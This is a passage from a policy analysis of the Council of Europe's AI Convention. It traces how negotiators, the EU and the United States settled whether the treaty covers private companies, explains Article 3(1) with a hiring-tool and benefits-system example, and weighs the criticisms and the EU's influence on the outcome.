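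The EU can also change what it delivers under the treaty by amending the Act. When the Act passed in 2024, most of its rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the omnibus, that would postpone them. Governments disagreed about the dates, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Bulgaria, Germany, Denmark and Finland favoured the original timetable, while Greece suggested December 2027 for all high-risk AI and the Czech Republic August 2028. Austria wanted a fixed timetable but was open to delaying fines.

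The AI Act's high-risk rules require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, which are the EU's most direct means of carrying out the Convention's provisions on risk. Until those rules apply, the EU has to rely on the Act's prohibitions and on other EU laws. The EU's declaration on how it will apply the Convention to companies refers to the AI Act without specifying a version or date, so the EU can probably amend the Act without asking the other parties.

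Postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules cannot breach the Convention before it enters into force, and in October 2026 the Convention still needed four more ratifications. If those come before the high-risk rules apply in full, the Convention will bind the EU while the main law for carrying it out applies only in part.

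## Whether the treaty binds private companies

Directive 14 of the October 2022 draft from the Council of the European Union contained all of the Commission's instructions on companies. It called for "clear rules applicable to public and private entities across the AI value chain", from developers to users, that also avoided "unnecessary and disproportionate burdens".

A treaty of this kind binds its parties, which then impose duties on companies through their own law, so no version of it would have bound companies directly. The negotiators disagreed about whether every party would have to impose such duties.

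The Commission also had a legal reason to want the treaty to cover private companies. In the draft decision's preamble, it explained the overlap between the treaty and the AI bill by noting that both covered systems "provided and used by either public or private entities". A treaty covering only public bodies would have overlapped much less with the bill, which would have weakened the EU's claim to exclusive competence.

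### Opt-in and opt-out

Under an opt-in model, the treaty covers companies only in countries whose governments choose to include them, while an opt-out model covers companies everywhere except where a government exempts them. A government that wants full coverage can have it under either model, so the choice of model matters mainly for governments that are reluctant or indifferent.

Euractiv observed in June 2023 that treaties usually let countries opt out of particular provisions, and that an opt-in would spare governments considerable public embarrassment. With an opt-in, they could leave their companies out of a human-rights treaty without having to announce it.

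### From the zero draft to the deal of March 2024

Hoxtell notes that respondents were already divided over whether to regulate the private sector directly when the CAI's predecessor held a public consultation in 2021. The zero draft of 2022 covered both public and private actors.

The United States insisted from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and existing law gave the Biden administration authority over federal agencies and their contractors but much less over other companies. According to Euractiv, American negotiators presented an opt-in clause at the CAI's session in early June 2023. Under this clause, the treaty would cover AI designed, developed or used "by or on behalf of the Party", and any party could declare that it would apply the treaty more widely.

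By December 2023 the draft contained three options for private companies, according to *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024). Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. Option A treated companies like public bodies. Options B and C treated them separately, but obliged every party either to take appropriate steps to realise the treaty's aims in the private sector or to address the risks there progressively.

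The CAI's session of 23–26 January 2024 ended in stalemate. The United States, the UK, Canada, Israel and Japan threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Only the UK had a vote in the CAI. The five had leverage because the other governments valued their signatures.

According to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, the Commission opposed the exemption because of its effect on human rights in the private sector. It offered an opt-out instead, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes as a right to exempt companies from certain obligations for a limited time. The text sent out before the final session contained several opt-out clauses. One set strict conditions and still required governments to address the risks from exempted companies.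 Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A but would have accepted that clause, because the treaty would still have covered companies by default.

EU governments did not all share the Commission's priorities. Squire Patton Boggs lists Germany, France, Spain, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania as preferring more signatories to a more ambitious text, and Hoxtell names the same eight. *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*, an article by the digital-policy project CADE, names all of them except Romania, but reports that they supported the limited scope itself. A government can prioritise wide participation without wanting to leave companies out, although in early 2024 that priority made leaving them out much more likely.

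The Commission and the American delegation settled the treaty's scope largely between themselves at the March session, according to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. Ævarsdóttir complained that the final wording came from the closed drafting group and reached the plenary too late for meaningful discussion.

### What Article 3(1) requires

Article 3(1) of the Convention has two parts (Council of Europe, 2024). The first, point (a), requires each party to apply the Convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors acting on their behalf.

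Point (b) concerns all other activities by private actors. Each party "shall address risks and impacts" arising from them in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It can do this in either of two ways:

- by applying Chapters II to VI of the Convention to companies, which contain the duties on human rights and democracy, the general principles, and the rules on remedies, risk assessment and implementation
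- by taking "other appropriate measures"

Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any time. It may not use point (b) to limit its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

"Other appropriate measures" is a loose standard. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), a commentary that helps to interpret the treaty but is not authoritative, states that merely acknowledging the risks is not enough. But a party need not pass any new law, and the measures may be administrative or voluntary. A government could therefore rely partly on an industry code of conduct.

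Commentators disagree about what to call this arrangement. Hoxtell writes that the opt-in approach prevailed, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* calls the right to take alternative measures an "opt-out mechanism". Neither label fits well. A true opt-in would leave a government that did nothing with no obligations regarding companies, but the Convention requires every party to address the risks and declare how. Nor is it a true opt-out, because Chapters II to VI don't apply to companies by default. Ævarsdóttir's description, "à la carte", is closer, though every party must choose some way to address the risks.

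Only the treaty's detailed obligations are accurately called "opt-in", because each party chooses whether to apply them to companies. In other respects, the final text is closer to Options B and C of the December draft than to the American proposal of June 2023, which placed no duty on parties regarding companies.

### A hiring tool and a benefits system

The Explanatory Report mentions recruitment among the uses of AI that can harm human rights. If a private employer ranked job applicants with software bought from a private firm, a government's obligations to those applicants would depend on its declaration.

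According to the Dutch Treaty Database, only three of the 21 signatories have made a declaration on companies: Norway, Ukraine and the EU. The table shows what these three and the United States would have to do once the Convention is in force, assuming Norway and Ukraine ratify it.

| Signatory | Declaration on companies | Hiring tool used by a private employer | Benefits system run for a ministry |
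|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Will apply Chapters II to VI | Full obligations | Full obligations |
| Ukraine | Will take other appropriate measures | Must address the risks, by means of its own choice | Full obligations |
| EU | Will apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act | Full obligations, carried out through EU law | Full obligations |
| United States | None | None unless it ratifies | None unless it ratifies |

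Norway would need measures to ensure that the tool is adequately transparent and does not discriminate, that someone is accountable for harm, and that applicants have a remedy if the tool violates their rights. Existing laws could be enough. The firm's own duties would come from Norwegian law.

Ukraine's declaration does not specify the measures Ukraine plans to take. A statute, official guidance for employers or a voluntary code might qualify, so a job applicant there could not tell from the declaration what protection to expect.

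In April 2026, the Council of the EU approved the Union's declaration, which commits the EU to the same chapters as Norway, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act. The Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk. The EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to amend it, according to DLA Piper's *EU bodies reach provisional agreement on AI Act* (2026). Parliament and the Council of the EU had both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems to apply, longform.social reported. Until then, job applicants would have to rely mainly on EU anti-discrimination and data protection law.

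The declaration also covers only companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, while the Convention covers a system's whole life, including its design. This difference hardly matters for a tool sold in the EU, because the AI Act's requirements affect how the provider designs it. But the declaration doesn't seem to cover a tool that a European firm built only for employers outside the EU.

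The United States has signed but not ratified, so the Convention would not oblige it to do anything about the tool. If it ratified, it could make the same choice as Ukraine.

If the same firm runs a ministry's system for deciding who receives welfare benefits, it is acting on the ministry's behalf, so point (a) applies and the declarations make no difference. Norway, Ukraine and the EU would all have to meet the full set of obligations. The Explanatory Report expressly includes work under contract with a public authority, public procurement and the private provision of public services under point (a). If the ministry also bought the hiring tool to recruit its own staff, that use would fall under point (a) too.

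The Convention may therefore give an applicant rejected by biased software stronger protection if they applied to a ministry than if they applied to a bank, even if both use the same product.

### The criticisms and the replies

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected before the deal. In a statement of 11 March 2024, quoted by Ævarsdóttir, it argued that limiting the treaty to public bodies and their contractors would "contradict the overall policy objective", because the Committee of Ministers had asked for a text that applied across all sectors. CADE reported that the EDPS also called the draft a "missed opportunity". The criticism was awkward for the Commission because the EU's delegation included EDPS representatives.

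The final wording partly answers this objection, since no party may ignore companies altogether. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, said that the text "strikes the right regulatory balance". Thomas Schneider, who chaired the CAI, argued that rules on AI had to be "binding yet flexible" so that countries could adapt them to their own legal systems. The need for flexibility is a reason to let countries use different means, but not a reason for a government to owe people less protection when the harm comes from a company.

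In an opinion adopted unanimously in April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". It pointed out that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights already requires states to protect people against abuses by private actors. A treaty that lets governments choose how far to apply its rules to companies is difficult to reconcile with that duty, and makes it harder to know what each government has promised.

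The Explanatory Report replies that existing human-rights obligations continue to apply, and that the drafters expect parties that choose other measures to develop their approach over time. The first point is correct but gives people nothing new. The second is only an expectation, although the Convention provides some ways to encourage it. Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, including on what it does about companies, and the Conference can issue non-binding recommendations.

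Ævarsdóttir welcomed the reporting duty as compensation for the weaker scope and thought reopening the negotiations was unrealistic. The Assembly instead urged all Council of Europe members to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratify. So far, Norway has promised to do so and Ukraine has not.

ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to Council of Europe AI Convention negotiators*, which dozens of organisations signed before the last session, warned of a "blank check" for companies, and AlgorithmWatch used the same phrase about Big Tech. Another letter from campaigners, to the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, argued that if the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards.

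Negotiators told Hoxtell that an opt-in would attract governments that were unwilling or politically unable to regulate their companies. The campaigners' answer is persuasive. The final text lets other countries keep the stronger safeguards, but it also offers all of them a concession made mainly for the United States, and Ukraine has already used that concession.

### How far the EU shaped the result

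Hoxtell gives the European Commission credit for three parts of the final text, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

Hoxtell writes that the Commission argued successfully for the duty to declare, but cites only the treaty, which does not show who proposed it. The claim is still plausible, because Commission officials wanted the treaty to make clear that companies have responsibilities too, and the American proposal of June 2023 had made declarations optional. Hoxtell interviewed seven people, including a Commission representative and a government participant in the talks, but does not say which of them, if any, supported this point.

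The claim about contractors is much weaker. Hoxtell credits EU resistance with ensuring that the treaty covers companies working for public bodies, but explains in the same report that the United States accepted this coverage because it matched existing American policy and the executive's legal powers. The United States was the EU's main opponent, and its own proposal already included systems used "on behalf of" a party, so the EU did not need to win this point.

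The third is the duty to address risks from all other companies. Hoxtell believes that the Commission's "critical voice" prevented the treaty from leaving these companies out entirely. The change from the American proposal to the final text supports this, as does the Commission's role as Washington's main counterpart in the last round. But Options B and C already contained a similar duty in December 2023, and Ævarsdóttir does not say who wrote them, so other governments may deserve part of the credit.

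There is also a good case that the EU helped to weaken the treaty. According to Hoxtell, the EU's central aim was to make the treaty relevant to as many countries as possible, even if that meant a less strict text, and the AI Act made such a text easy to accept. Eight member governments reportedly cared more about getting signatures than about an ambitious text, which made any threat by the Commission to hold out less believable. EU states also held most of the CAI's votes, so the Americans could not have imposed an opt-in if those states had been determined to refuse it.

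Refusing the compromise would have gained less than this majority suggests, because the Commission's own opt-out would also have let the United States exempt American companies, at least for a time. The two models would have differed more for countries with no strong objection to covering companies, and their residents lost most from the compromise. Under an opt-out, those countries would have had to announce an exemption publicly to avoid the full obligations.

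The EU had some success in resisting the exclusion of private companies, but it gave up full coverage as the default when insisting on it might have kept some governments from signing. All five governments that had threatened to stay out of the Convention have since signed it, but none has ratified it. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration.
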